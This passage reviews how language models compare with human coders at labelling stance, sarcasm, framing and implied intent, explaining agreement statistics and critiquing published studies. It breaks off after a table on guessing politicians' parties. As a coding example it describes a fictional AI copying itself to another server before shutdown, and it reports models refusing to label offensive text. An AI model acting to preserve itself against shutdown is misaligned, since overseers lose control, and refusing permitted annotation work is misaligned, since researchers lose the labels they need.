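# How language models compare with crowd workers and expert coders at labelling stance, irony, framing and implied intent, and what this predicts for labelling depictions of AI

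## Coders, codebooks and the measurement of agreement

Content analysis is a social-science method for turning text into data. A researcher who wants to know how American newspapers covered an epidemic, for example, writes down a set of categories and the rules for applying them. Readers then label each article, and the researcher counts the labels. The method grew out of research on mass communication in the 1950s. At that time, according to White and Marsh's *Content Analysis* (2006), it mostly meant counting recurring and easily identified features of a text. Many other fields have since adopted it.

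The written rules for labelling are called the codebook, and whoever applies them is a coder (computer scientists usually say annotator). Reading is slow and expensive, so researchers have long looked for cheaper coders. They have tried paid workers on online platforms and, since 2023, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can give such a model the codebook and a document and ask for a label. Any coder will find it hard to label meanings that a text implies without stating, such as whose side an author is on, whether a compliment is sincere, or what a character intends.

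AI safety researchers can use this kind of coding. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of which is about AI, including a good deal of fiction about machines that lie to their makers. Such text may affect how a model trained on it behaves, and researchers have begun to test this by pretraining models on it. To study the effect or filter the text, they need to know which documents show an AI system deceiving people, seeking power or protecting itself. A depiction label records whether a document shows any of these behaviours.

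### From a concept to a label

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described measurement as having four levels. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted their scheme to the evaluation of AI systems in *Position*. The first level is the background concept, everything people mean by a word such as "democracy". The researcher narrows this to a systematized concept, one explicit definition for one study. The researcher then uses the definition to develop the instruments, which include the codebook and any rule for combining labels into a score. Applying the instruments to documents gives the measurements, the fourth level.

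Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. A researcher first picks the groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, for instance) and a definition of demeaning text, perhaps text with dehumanizing or offensive associations. That definition is still too loose to code, because two readers could accept it and disagree about which documents fit. The researcher then goes to the literature for concrete linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The coder counts how often each pattern occurs, and the sum of the counts is the measurement. Coders need guidelines that define every pattern, with examples and counterexamples, followed by training and a pilot round to find whatever the guidelines left unclear.

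Keeping the two levels apart matters because people can disagree at either one, and the remedies differ. For example, better coders will not settle whether an AI character that withholds a fact without lying counts as deceptive, because that depends on the definition of deception.

In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 3,314 news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. Two members of the team read articles separately, compared notes and wrote a codebook for deciding which articles were really about mpox. They then read 100 relevant articles closely, over several rounds, and wrote a second codebook with seven ways of presenting the epidemic. Finally, they coded 100 articles for the presence of each, in two rounds. The team used only the first author's labels from the second round as the reference labels, often called a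 gold standard, against which it scored everything else.

### Who does the coding

The studies use four kinds of coder. A crowd worker does small paid tasks through an online platform and has little or no training in the codebook. A trained coder, often a research assistant, has practised with the codebook and usually discussed hard cases with other coders. An expert coder has research knowledge of the subject. The fourth kind is a language model. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, defines a model coder as a specific model version with a specific prompt and specific sampling settings, which control how random the output is. Changing any of these produces a different coder. Companies also update and withdraw their models, so a researcher may be unable to use the same coder a year later.

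Coders do not always fit one of these descriptions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, did the human coding themselves. As doctoral students with training in political science, they know more about the material than most research assistants. But they deliberately skipped practice rounds and discussion so that they would have only the information that the models had. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. When a study reports that a model matches "humans", it helps to check how those humans prepared.

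Expertise helps most where the concepts are specialised. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) writes that experts are often essential for labelling legal text, while pooled labels from non-experts can be quite reliable for simpler tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. James also warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree because they share a bias. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues point out that sociolinguists would spot the linguistic patterns and members of the targeted groups would bring experience that the linguists lack. Crowd workers would cost the least but need the most training.

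### Stance, irony, frames and implied intent

Manifest content is what a coder can tabulate from the surface of a text. *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims* gives as examples an article's word count, the number of people it quotes and the appearance of particular words. Latent content is what a reader has to infer, such as political slant or the author's motives. Nakamura and colleagues, following the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, hold that readers bring meaning to the words, so two careful coders can read the same passage differently without either being mistaken.

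Stance is the position an author takes for or against a target. Someone who comments "My drive to work used to take twenty minutes" under a news item about a new bus lane is opposing the lane without saying so. Labelling stance requires local knowledge. In *Automated stance detection in complex topics and small languages*, a study of how Estonian news media write about immigration, both the human coders and the classifier had trouble with sarcasm and with dog-whistles, phrases whose hostile meaning only some readers catch.

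Irony is the use of words to mean something other than what they literally say, usually the opposite, as when someone says "lovely weather" in a hailstorm. Sarcasm is irony that mocks someone, as in "great job" said to a person who has just dropped the cake. A coder who misses the sarcasm in a political post will often get its stance backwards.

Kunjar and colleagues adopt the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing, which is making some aspects of an issue more salient to promote a particular account of the problem, its cause, its moral weight or its remedy. They contrast "Smoking risks your personal health" with "Second-hand smoke risks your family's health". Both statements are true, but the second presents smoking as a danger to the smoker's family rather than to the smoker.

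Implied intent is an unstated aim that a text leads the reader to attribute to a speaker or character. Suppose that in a short story an AI system copies itself to a second server an hour before engineers switch off the first, and the text never mentions a wish to survive. One coder might infer a motive from the order of events and label this as self-preservation, while another might not because the text doesn't state one. If the codebook doesn't specify how much inference to allow, both coders have followed it.

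### Four ways to score agreement

Take two coders who each read the same *N* documents and either flag a document or leave it alone. Let *a* be the number of documents that both flag, *b* and *c* the numbers that only the first or only the second flags, and *d* the number that neither flags. Percent agreement, also called raw agreement, is the share of documents on which they match:

$$P_o = \frac{a + d}{N}$$

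The trouble is that coders who label at random will also match some of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of documents that the first and second coder flag, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if they flagged documents at those rates independently of each other. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

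Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement that the coders show and $D_e$ the disagreement that would arise if someone shuffled all their labels and dealt them out to the documents at random. With two coders and a yes-or-no label, the formula in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, comes to

$$\alpha = 1 - (2N - 1)\,\frac{b + c}{n_1 n_0}$$

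where $n_1$ counts all the "yes" labels from both coders together and $n_0$ all the "no" labels. In Krippendorff's own example two coders judge ten items and match on six of them. Alpha is 0.095, barely above nothing.

Alpha can also handle more than two coders, missing labels and ordered scales. For these reasons, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed it as the field's standard in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Treating a scale as ordered can change alpha considerably. In their demonstration, five coders rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale for how competitive a political challenger looked. Alpha was 0.76 when near misses counted as small disagreements and 0.48 when every mismatch counted the same.

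Hayes and Krippendorff show that alpha for two coders approaches Scott's pi in large samples. Scott's pi is an older coefficient that pools the two coders' labels before calculating chance agreement, so James's guide is not quite right to treat alpha for two coders as equivalent to Cohen's kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa because it can be higher when coders flag at different rates than when they flag at the same rate. The objection is sound, though the effect is often tiny. If two coders disagree on 50 of 1,000 documents and give 100 flags between them, alpha is 0.474 however they divide the flags. Kappa is also 0.474 when each gives 50, and 0.481 when one gives 25 and the other 75.

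F1 comes from machine learning and starts by treating one coder's labels as the reference. Precision is the share of the other coder's flags that the reference confirms. Recall is the share of the reference's flags that the other coder found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

The second form shows that it makes no difference which coder serves as the reference, and that *d*, the documents nobody flagged, drops out. (Kunjar and colleagues give the correct formula for F1, but their verbal definition of recall, as the share of a coder's "no" labels that the reference confirms, belongs to a different measure, negative predictive value.)

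### What happens when the label is rare

Suppose two coders read 1,000 documents and each flags 50, with 25 flags in common. They disagree on 50 documents and match on the other 950, so raw agreement is 95%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, and alpha is the same to two decimals. If each coder instead flags 500 documents, with 475 flags in common, they still disagree on 50 and raw agreement is still 95%, but chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.90.

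In real studies, coders can have high raw agreement but low alpha when a label is rare. Nakamura and colleagues recoded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, their raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. The three coders agreed 90% of the time on whether a text dealt with commercial issues, one of these rare labels, but alpha was 0.37. They agreed about as often (88%) on fiscal policy, a much more common label, and alpha was 0.73.

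Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a defect. They often call it the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case where observed agreement is high and kappa is negative. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the main complaint, which is that kappa corrects for chance as if coders always guessed. Real coders may agree that most documents are negative because they can see that they are, but kappa discounts this agreement as chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a study of language models as graders of AI safety, reports raw agreement next to kappa and alpha for this reason.

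The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that stays high when one label dominates. For a yes-or-no label, chance agreement under AC1 is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of documents that the coders flag. The table adds AC1 to the two cases above and includes a third case, in which the second coder never flags anything.

| Each coder's flags, out of 1,000 documents | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | F1 | AC1 |
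|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50, with 25 shared | 95% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 500 and 500, with 475 shared | 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50 and 0 | 95% | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The last row shows a serious problem with using AC1 for rare labels. A coder who did no work scores slightly higher than one who found half of the first coder's cases. If the researcher cares about the flagged documents, as with depiction labels, 0.47 is a fair summary of the first row, because each coder confirmed only half of what the other flagged. F1 supports the same conclusion.

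Critics of kappa have a better case when kappa is used to compare studies. Suppose two coders each catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, with independent errors. Their kappa is about 0.78 if half of the documents are true cases but about 0.42 if only 2% are, even though their error rates are the same. So kappa from a sample enriched with likely positives does not apply to the full corpus, and neither does precision. Small samples add to the problem. Nakamura and colleagues note that with 100 texts and a rare label, changing a single label can shift alpha dramatically.

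All this makes fixed thresholds hard to defend. Kunjar and colleagues follow a common convention and treat a kappa above 0.6 as reasonably reliable. Content analysts who use alpha often ask for at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. James notes that no threshold is universally accepted and recommends reporting a confidence interval. For a rare label, it would also help to publish the four counts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, so that readers can calculate every coefficient in the table.

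### Reliability and validity

Agreement between coders is evidence of reliability. Hayes and Krippendorff use "reliability" chiefly in the sense of reproducibility, so different people who apply the same instructions to the same documents should produce the same data. Validity is a separate property. Kunjar and colleagues quote a definition under which a measure is valid if it captures "the intended, and only the intended, concept".

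Perfect reliability is easy to get if validity doesn't matter. Two coders applying a rule that flags every document containing both "robot" and "kill" will agree completely, but they will also flag news reports of factory accidents and miss a story about an AI that copied itself to a second server. Nakamura and colleagues describe a tension between the two goals. A mechanical rule is easy to replicate but tends to lose the concept, while leaving more to the reader's judgement recovers the concept but allows more disagreement. To code their seven frames more reliably, Kunjar and colleagues had coders look for explicit statements of a frame and avoid relying on connotations. The coders reached 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.84, which is very good, but these figures probably overstate how reliably they would code frames that a text only suggests.

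Coders can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) makes this point about any coders who share interpretive limitations, and it applies especially to language models. Hayes and Krippendorff require coders to work independently of each other. Two runs of one model meet that requirement only formally, and two models trained on much the same text may not be much better. High agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than the same figure from two people with different backgrounds.

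Showing validity is harder because abstract concepts have no directly observable truth to check labels against. Wallach and colleagues list several kinds of partial evidence, including whether the definition and labels look reasonable to an outsider, whether the labels agree with other accepted measures of the same concept and differ from measures of things it should exclude, and whether they predict what they ought to predict. Evidence from one setting may not hold in another, so researchers have to check validity again whenever they apply a codebook to new material.

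Most tests of language models score the model against reference labels, and the procedures for producing those labels vary a lot. Some teams use one author's reading, while others use adjudication, settling disagreements by discussion or by a further coder's decision. Haman kept only the items on which three language models agreed unanimously, then checked the labels personally. This gives a stable reference, but Haman notes that it covers clearly classifiable cases and leaves out borderline ones. Nakamura and colleagues point out that there are three possible explanations when a model's label differs from the reference label: the model is wrong, the reference is wrong, or the text and the codebook support both readings. Researchers cannot tell which explanation applies from the score alone.

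## Tests that score models against researchers' labels

Models' scores for labelling implied meaning have ranged from below chance to 99.8% agreement with researchers' labels. Models have improved a lot since the first tests, but much of the variation comes from how each team chose its texts and made its reference labels.

### The first tests, in 2023

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports an early and much-cited test on 6,183 tweets and newspaper articles, most of them about content moderation, which means removing or flagging users' posts on social media. For the stance task, coders decided whether a tweet was for, against or neutral towards Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. For one framing task, they decided whether a text presented content moderation as a problem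 or a solution, and for another, they chose among fourteen policy angles, such as morality or the economy.

Two of three trained political science students labelled each text, and their labels served as the reference. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received the same instructions. GPT-3.5 was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. Kunjar and colleagues found that its accuracy on the framing tasks ranged from 30% to 80%, depending on the dataset.

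Gilardi and colleagues found that two crowd workers gave a text the same label 56% of the time and two trained students 79%. Two runs of GPT-3.5 matched 91% of the time at the default temperature (the setting for randomness) and 97% at a lower one. Two runs of one model are hardly independent coders, so the 97% shows only that the model is consistent, although Gilardi and colleagues present these results as the model exceeding the trained students.

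The accuracy figures leave out many hard cases because the team scored only the texts to which both students had given the same label. On average, this removed about a fifth of the texts. The team also could not test models on stance, topic and policy frames in the newspaper articles, because there were no reference labels. In an appendix, Gilardi and colleagues report that their attempts to have people code these "were not successful", because the articles mostly revolved around platforms' policies and actions.

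Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-source LLMs for text annotation*, extended the test to 9,777 texts and more models, with the same rule about disagreements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the crowd workers on all 11 tasks, and the small open model Llama 3 8B beat them on 10. The result looks solid for these tasks, though crowd workers who match each other 56% of the time are a low standard to beat. The absolute scores were less stable than the ranking. One older open model's accuracy on stance rose from 53.7% to 70.7% when the team lowered the model's temperature.

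Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, tested 13 models on a wider range of tasks, using existing datasets and up to 500 texts from each. The best model's kappa against the existing labels was 0.58 for stance towards Donald Trump in tweets, 0.52 for telling sarcasm, simile, metaphor and idiom apart, and 0.20 for implicit hate.

In the implicit-hate task, coders had to sort coded or indirect language from US hate groups into six categories, including "white grievance" and "inferiority language". GPT-3.5 tended to fall back on the most familiar category, stereotypes, which accounted for 64% of its errors. The best prompted model had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) of about 32, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 62.5. GPT-4 scored 3.7, below the 16.7 expected from random guessing. This may be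 partly because models often refused to engage with offensive language, as Ziems and colleagues had noticed. These scores are weak evidence of how well current models recognise veiled hostility, but they show how a model can miss a specialist's category by substituting an everyday one.

### Frames in full-length news articles

In the mpox study, Kunjar and colleagues scored models on all 100 articles, including those on which the two coders had disagreed. The coders' kappa, averaged over the seven frames, was 0.57 at first and rose to 0.84 after they discussed their differences and coded again. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.63 against the first author's second-round labels. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52, and Llama 3.1 8B, which the team ran on an ordinary computer, scored 0.46. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model that has to learn a task from labelled examples,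 scored 0.45.

| Frame | Share of articles | People, round 1 | People, round 2 | DeBERTa | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission routes | 38% | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Racial disparities and stigmatizing name | 12% | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
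| Epidemic preparedness and surveillance | 31% | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Average | | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Kunjar and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperformed the models. This is true of the second round, except on the frame about racial disparities, where Claude was slightly ahead. But in the first round, Claude did better than the people on five of the seven frames.

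The second-round comparison is also a bit unfair to the models. By then the second coder had discussed the disagreements with the first author, whose labels became the reference, while Claude had only the written instructions. The discussion may have helped both people understand the frames better, or it may have taught the second coder how the first author tends to decide. Either would raise kappa. The team tried to give models a similar advantage through human feedback and fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples), but neither closed the gap. Fine-tuning on 400 articles raised Llama's average from 0.46 to 0.48.

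Claude scored surprisingly low on sexual stigma and transmission routes, at 0.47, while even a simple program that ignores word order scored 0.55. The two people had agreed fairly well on this frame from the start, and the simple program could detect it from vocabulary alone, so it is unlikely to be too subtle for Claude. Claude may have defined the frame differently from the first author, while the simpler programs did better because they had learned from the author's labels. But this is only a guess, because Llama had the same labels to learn from and didn't improve on this frame at all.

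Some of the figures are based on very few articles. Only 9 of the 100 contained human-interest stories. A coder who found eight of these and wrongly flagged one other article would get a kappa of 0.88, and missing a second one would lower it to 0.81.

The models did much better on the more literal question of whether a news article from the same collection was really about mpox. Every model reached a kappa of at least 0.80, and Claude reached 0.88. People found this question easier too, with a first-round kappa of 0.82.

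### Stance in headlines

*Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a much higher score on a related task. It sorts headlines about the 2026 measles outbreak in Bangladesh, taken from seven English-language newspapers, into four stances: amplifying the risk, assigning blame, reassuring the reader or giving neutral information. Two people labelled 153 headlines and reached a kappa of only 0.48. A third analyst settled their 67 disagreements by applying the codebook's decision rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 0.89 against the resulting labels.

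The decision rules probably explain most of why the model agrees so well with the reference even though the people behind it agreed so poorly with each other. Under one rule, a headline that gives a number of deaths or cases counts as risk amplification, even if nothing in it sounds alarming. Under another, a headline that mentions a shortage assigns blame only if it says that someone or something was at fault. The model's prompt came from the same codebook and included five worked examples. So for the disputed headlines, the test compares the model with another coder who was applying the same rules.

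An accuracy of 93% means that the model missed about 11 of the 153 headlines. Even if all 11 were among the 67 disputed ones, the model matched the third analyst on the other 56, or 84%. This is good evidence that a cheap model can apply explicit rules consistently. It is weaker evidence that, where no rule decides, the model can tell reassurance from neutral information, one of the distinctions on which the first two coders had disagreed. Ahmed reports that the first two coders did not see the model's labels, but does not say whether the third analyst did.

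The model under-detected blame by about 17%, so Ahmed treats the blame counts for the full set of 403 headlines as lower bounds.

### Sarcasm on television and in synthetic posts

Scores for sarcasm vary even more. MUStARD++ is a dataset of utterances from television shows. People labelled each utterance as sarcastic or sincere with the sound and picture available. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the words. GPT-4o scored a macro-F1 of 67.5%, and two versions of Llama 3.1 scored 61.5% and 63.6%. Guessing at random between two equally common labels would score about 50%.

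GPT-4o's low score may partly reflect missing information, because some of the reference labels depend on a facial expression or gesture that it wasn't given. Li and colleagues also trained a conventional classifier on the human labels, and from the text alone it reached 69.1%, barely more than GPT-4o scored without that training. The two figures come from different subsets of the data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that in many of these cases the words alone aren't enough to determine the label.

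Haman reports 99.8% agreement for the best model on ContentBench, a set of 1,000 social-media-style posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote half of the posts. Coders sort them into sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions and statements about procedure. The set contains 100 posts from each category and another 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 had misclassified.

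Sarcasm here means exaggerated praise for weak evidence. One post praises a trial of two-minute mindfulness exercises that raised scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test, calling it "exactly the kind of robust, scalable impact we need". Readers can only recognise the sarcasm if they know that 0.8 points is a trivial gain. Only 11 of the 59 models in the study labelled this post correctly, and the rest labelled it as sincere praise. In the balanced half, models on average found 52% of the sarcastic posts but at least 93% of the posts in every other category. Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B, which can run on a home computer, caught only 4% of the harder sarcastic posts, while several leading models caught all of them.

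The reference labels came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Being related to these models explains little of the high scores at most. Six of the ten best performers are Google models, but models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Meta also scored above 98%, and none of those companies' models wrote or labelled the posts. A bigger limitation is that no team of people coded the posts, so the 99.8% shows that a cheap model can reproduce the labels on which three expensive ones agree. Haman presents the results as agreement with a documented procedure and doesn't claim that the models match trained coders.

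### Specialist concepts and a single expert

Some concepts are so specialised that a research team can find only one person qualified to make the reference labels. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, studied how cognitive scientists write about Bayesian models, which describe perception and thought as calculations with probabilities. A realist holds that minds and brains really perform these calculations, while an instrumentalist treats the models as useful mathematical tools. Cognitive scientists seldom name their position, so a coder has to infer it from their phrasing.

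One expert placed 251 quotations on a seven-band realism scale. The team used 151 to refine a prompt, 50 to check it during development and 50 for a final test. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the final 50, the study reports an alpha of 0.74 for the bands and an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical scores) of 0.79. This level of agreement is impressive for a philosophical position that authors rarely state.

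The three models then coded 6,858 quotations from 210 articles. They agreed with each other about as well, with an alpha of 0.76 overall, but alpha was only 0.16 for quotations in the three middle bands. Part of this drop occurs because the middle bands sit close together on the scale, which leaves little variation for coders to agree about, while the two most common bands are far apart and easy to distinguish. But some of the disagreements are large. For a passage containing the claim that neurons "must represent probability distributions", GPT-5.1 gave a realism score of 85 out of 100, Gemini 81 and Claude 36. Kucuk and colleagues suspect that people would disagree about the same passages, but they can't check this because they had only one expert.

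They also describe two ways the prompts had inflated the scores. With one early prompt, the models scored 0.81 on a combined measure because they gave nearly every quotation the midpoint of its band, which made their numbers match without any finer judgement. Some prompts also included a default band and roughly how common each band was. Removing these hints lowered scores by about 0.04. The expert found both problems by inspecting the outputs and prompts.

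Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, compared a model with students and a senior researcher. The task was to decide whether each sentence in a TED talk evaluates something and, if so, whether it expresses an emotion, judges a person's behaviour or character, or appraises a thing. Twenty-four linguistics students coded 22 talks, with two students coding each talk. The students' agreement on whether a sentence evaluates something, measured by kappa, was above 0.50 in only four of the eleven subject areas. Their agreement on the three types of evaluation, measured by alpha, ranged from slightly below zero to 0.54.

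The senior researcher labelled 440 sentences as the reference. Against these labels, the Qwen3-30B model had an F1 of 0.79 on whether a sentence was evaluative, and a fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.77 on the type of evaluation. Imamovic and colleagues conclude that models can help with such complex coding. The comparison with the students adds little support, because none of them were native English speakers, they had no time for discussion rounds, and the guidelines didn't specify whether to code the explicit or the implied evaluation in a sentence. F1 is also hard to judge without knowing how common the label is. If 65% of the sentences were evaluative, a coder who labelled every sentence evaluative would also score 0.79.

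The model and the researcher could each mark a sentence as ambiguous between types of evaluation, but they never marked the same sentence.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Study | Texts | Reference labels | Agreement between people | Best model result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunjar and colleagues | 100 news articles | One author, after discussion with a second coder | Kappa 0.57, then 0.84 | Kappa 0.63 |
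| Ahmed | 153 headlines | Two coders, with a third settling 67 disagreements by rule | Kappa 0.48 | Kappa 0.89 |
| Li and colleagues | Television dialogue | Existing labels, some based on visual cues | Not reported | Macro-F1 67.5% |
| Haman | 1,000 synthetic posts | Three models in full agreement, checked by the author | None measured | 99.8% agreement |
| Kucuk and colleagues | 50 quotations from articles | One expert | None measured | Alpha 0.74 |
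| Imamovic and colleagues | Sentences from TED talks | One senior researcher | Kappa above 0.50 in four of eleven areas | F1 0.77 to 0.79 |

Even if these scores all used the same metric, they would not be a sound basis for ranking the tasks, because dropping the texts on which coders disagree can raise a score considerably without any change in the model. Suppose that 58% of texts are clear and 42% are so ambiguous that each coder chooses between two labels at random. Two coders who always agree on the clear texts will then agree on 79% of all texts, the same rate as Gilardi and colleagues' students. A model that labels 95% of the clear texts correctly and chooses at random on the rest will match one coder on 76% of all texts, but on 83% of those where the coders agreed.

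Researchers can also remove hard cases by changing the categories. Ahmed's two coders had a kappa of 0.37 when they sorted headlines into negative, neutral and positive. Ahmed then merged neutral with positive, and kappa rose to 0.78. The merge was reasonable, but the model's sentiment score of 0.75 applies only to the easier distinction between negative headlines and all others.

In ContentBench, selection for clear posts begins when the posts are written. The generating models were instructed to make each post easy for a human reader to interpret and to limit it to one main point. As a result, the three labelling models agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the balanced half, so requiring unanimity removed only 18. Real posts are often muddled or depend on an earlier conversation, and some of their writers haven't made up their minds.

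The selection of items can also make people look worse at labelling than they are. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3 to label 11,024 podcast utterances for sarcasm, and the models disagreed on 2,884 of them. Two doctoral students in phonetics reviewed only those 2,884 and reached a kappa of 0.58, which therefore doesn't show how well people recognise sarcasm in podcasts generally.

Settling coders' disagreements by explicit rules probably accounts for much of the difference between Ahmed's 0.89 and Kunjar and colleagues' 0.63. A more capable model is unlikely to explain it, because both studies used Claude models from 2025 and Ahmed's model was the smaller one. Kunjar and colleagues' coders also had a rule, to look for explicit statements, but they resolved their differences by discussion. Claude could use what the two coders worked out in discussion only if it was also in the written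 codebook.

Headlines are much shorter than articles, which must matter as well. In the mpox study, a frame counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the article, so a coder had many chances to go wrong. If a model has a 1% chance of wrongly seeing a frame in any given paragraph, it will wrongly flag about 26% of articles that are 30 paragraphs long. The open models produced many false positives, which fits this explanation. Kunjar and colleagues also cite earlier work on COVID-19 press releases in which document length was a major factor in GPT-4's performance. But length can't be the only reason, because every model was good at recognising which articles were about mpox.

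ContentBench gives the best evidence on how a model's age affects its scores, because the posts, the prompt and the reference labels stay the same. GPT-3.5 agreed with 79.6% of the labels in the balanced half, where the best newer models were nearly perfect. Models improved this much in about two and a half years, so the low scores from 2023 are a poor guide to what models can do now. Newer models have since replaced even the strongest ones in the table. However, a better model still can't recover a facial expression from a transcript or guess an unwritten convention between two coders.

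### When the reference is wrong

All of these scores count a mismatch as the model's error. Suppose that a label is either yes or no, that the reference is wrong on a share $e$ of texts, and that the model is wrong on a share $m$, independently of the reference. They will agree on a share

$$A = (1 - e)(1 - m) + em$$

of the texts. The second term is there because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question match. If the reference is wrong 10% of the time and the model 5%, they agree on 86% of texts. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the reference 5%, they also agree on 86%, so the score is the same whichever is the better coder. With a reference that is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect model would score 90%, and a model that copied every mistake would score 100%.

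Ziems and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the dataset of figurative language by examining the 29 texts that every model had apparently got wrong. Six had the wrong reference label, and in five of those six, two models had given the right answer. In three more, the models had named a figure of speech that was also present in the sentence. The models therefore deserved at least partial credit for nearly a third of the 29 texts. A classifier trained on the same dataset had a macro-F1 of 99.2, which would be hard to reach without learning some of the dataset's mistakes.

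When content is latent, it may be unclear what counts as a mistake. In a study by Imamovic and colleagues, the senior researcher and one student took the sentence "We have knowledge" as a positive appraisal, while another student took it as a plain statement of fact. Imamovic and colleagues attribute the second reading to a missed meaning, perhaps through fatigue, but accept that the sentence looks purely factual. A model that read it as a fact would lose a point. The students agreed with each other most on the talks about entertainment, yet their agreement with the researcher on those talks was among the lowest for any area. They may have shared a misunderstanding or a reasonable reading that the researcher rejected.

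Checking the mismatches by hand, as Ziems and colleagues did, helps with some of this, but it misses texts to which the model and the reference give the same wrong label. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their podcast labels, since their reviewers never looked at the 8,140 utterances on which the two models agreed. The reviewers also read the models' explanations before deciding. Haman cites experimental evidence that model suggestions shift people's labels on subjective tasks, and that using such labels as a reference can inflate a model's measured performance.

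Other designs avoid some of these problems. Petter Törnberg had coders infer Twitter users' party affiliation, which doesn't depend on how anyone reads the tweets. Nakamura and colleagues had people and models recode texts from 14 studies side by side.

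## Tests where the truth is known independently of any coder

Some labels have a correct answer that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the text. For example, a senator belongs to a particular party, and a player in a board game knows whether their message to an ally was a lie. Researchers can use such a fact about the author as the reference, show coders only the text, and score people and models in the same way. A model can then beat the experts, which is impossible when the experts' labels are the reference. In most of these tests, both people and models are often wrong.

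### Guessing a politician's party

*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) used 500 tweets that US politicians posted in the two months before the 2020 election, 250 from each party. Coders had to answer "Democrat" or "Republican" and guess if they were unsure. GPT-4 received a short instruction and no labelled examples. Ten crowd workers labelled each tweet, and three researchers with PhDs in political science or related fields labelled all 500. Törnberg also trained two conventional classifiers on 10,000 other tweets: BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and naive Bayes, which only counts words.

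| Coder | Accuracy | Errors in 500 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 33 |
| Experts, majority vote | 86.0% | 70 |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 85.4% | 73 |
| Experts, average | 83.0% | 85 |
| BERT | 80.8% | 96 |
| Crowd workers, average | 80.4% | 98 |
| Naive Bayes | 79.2% | 104 |

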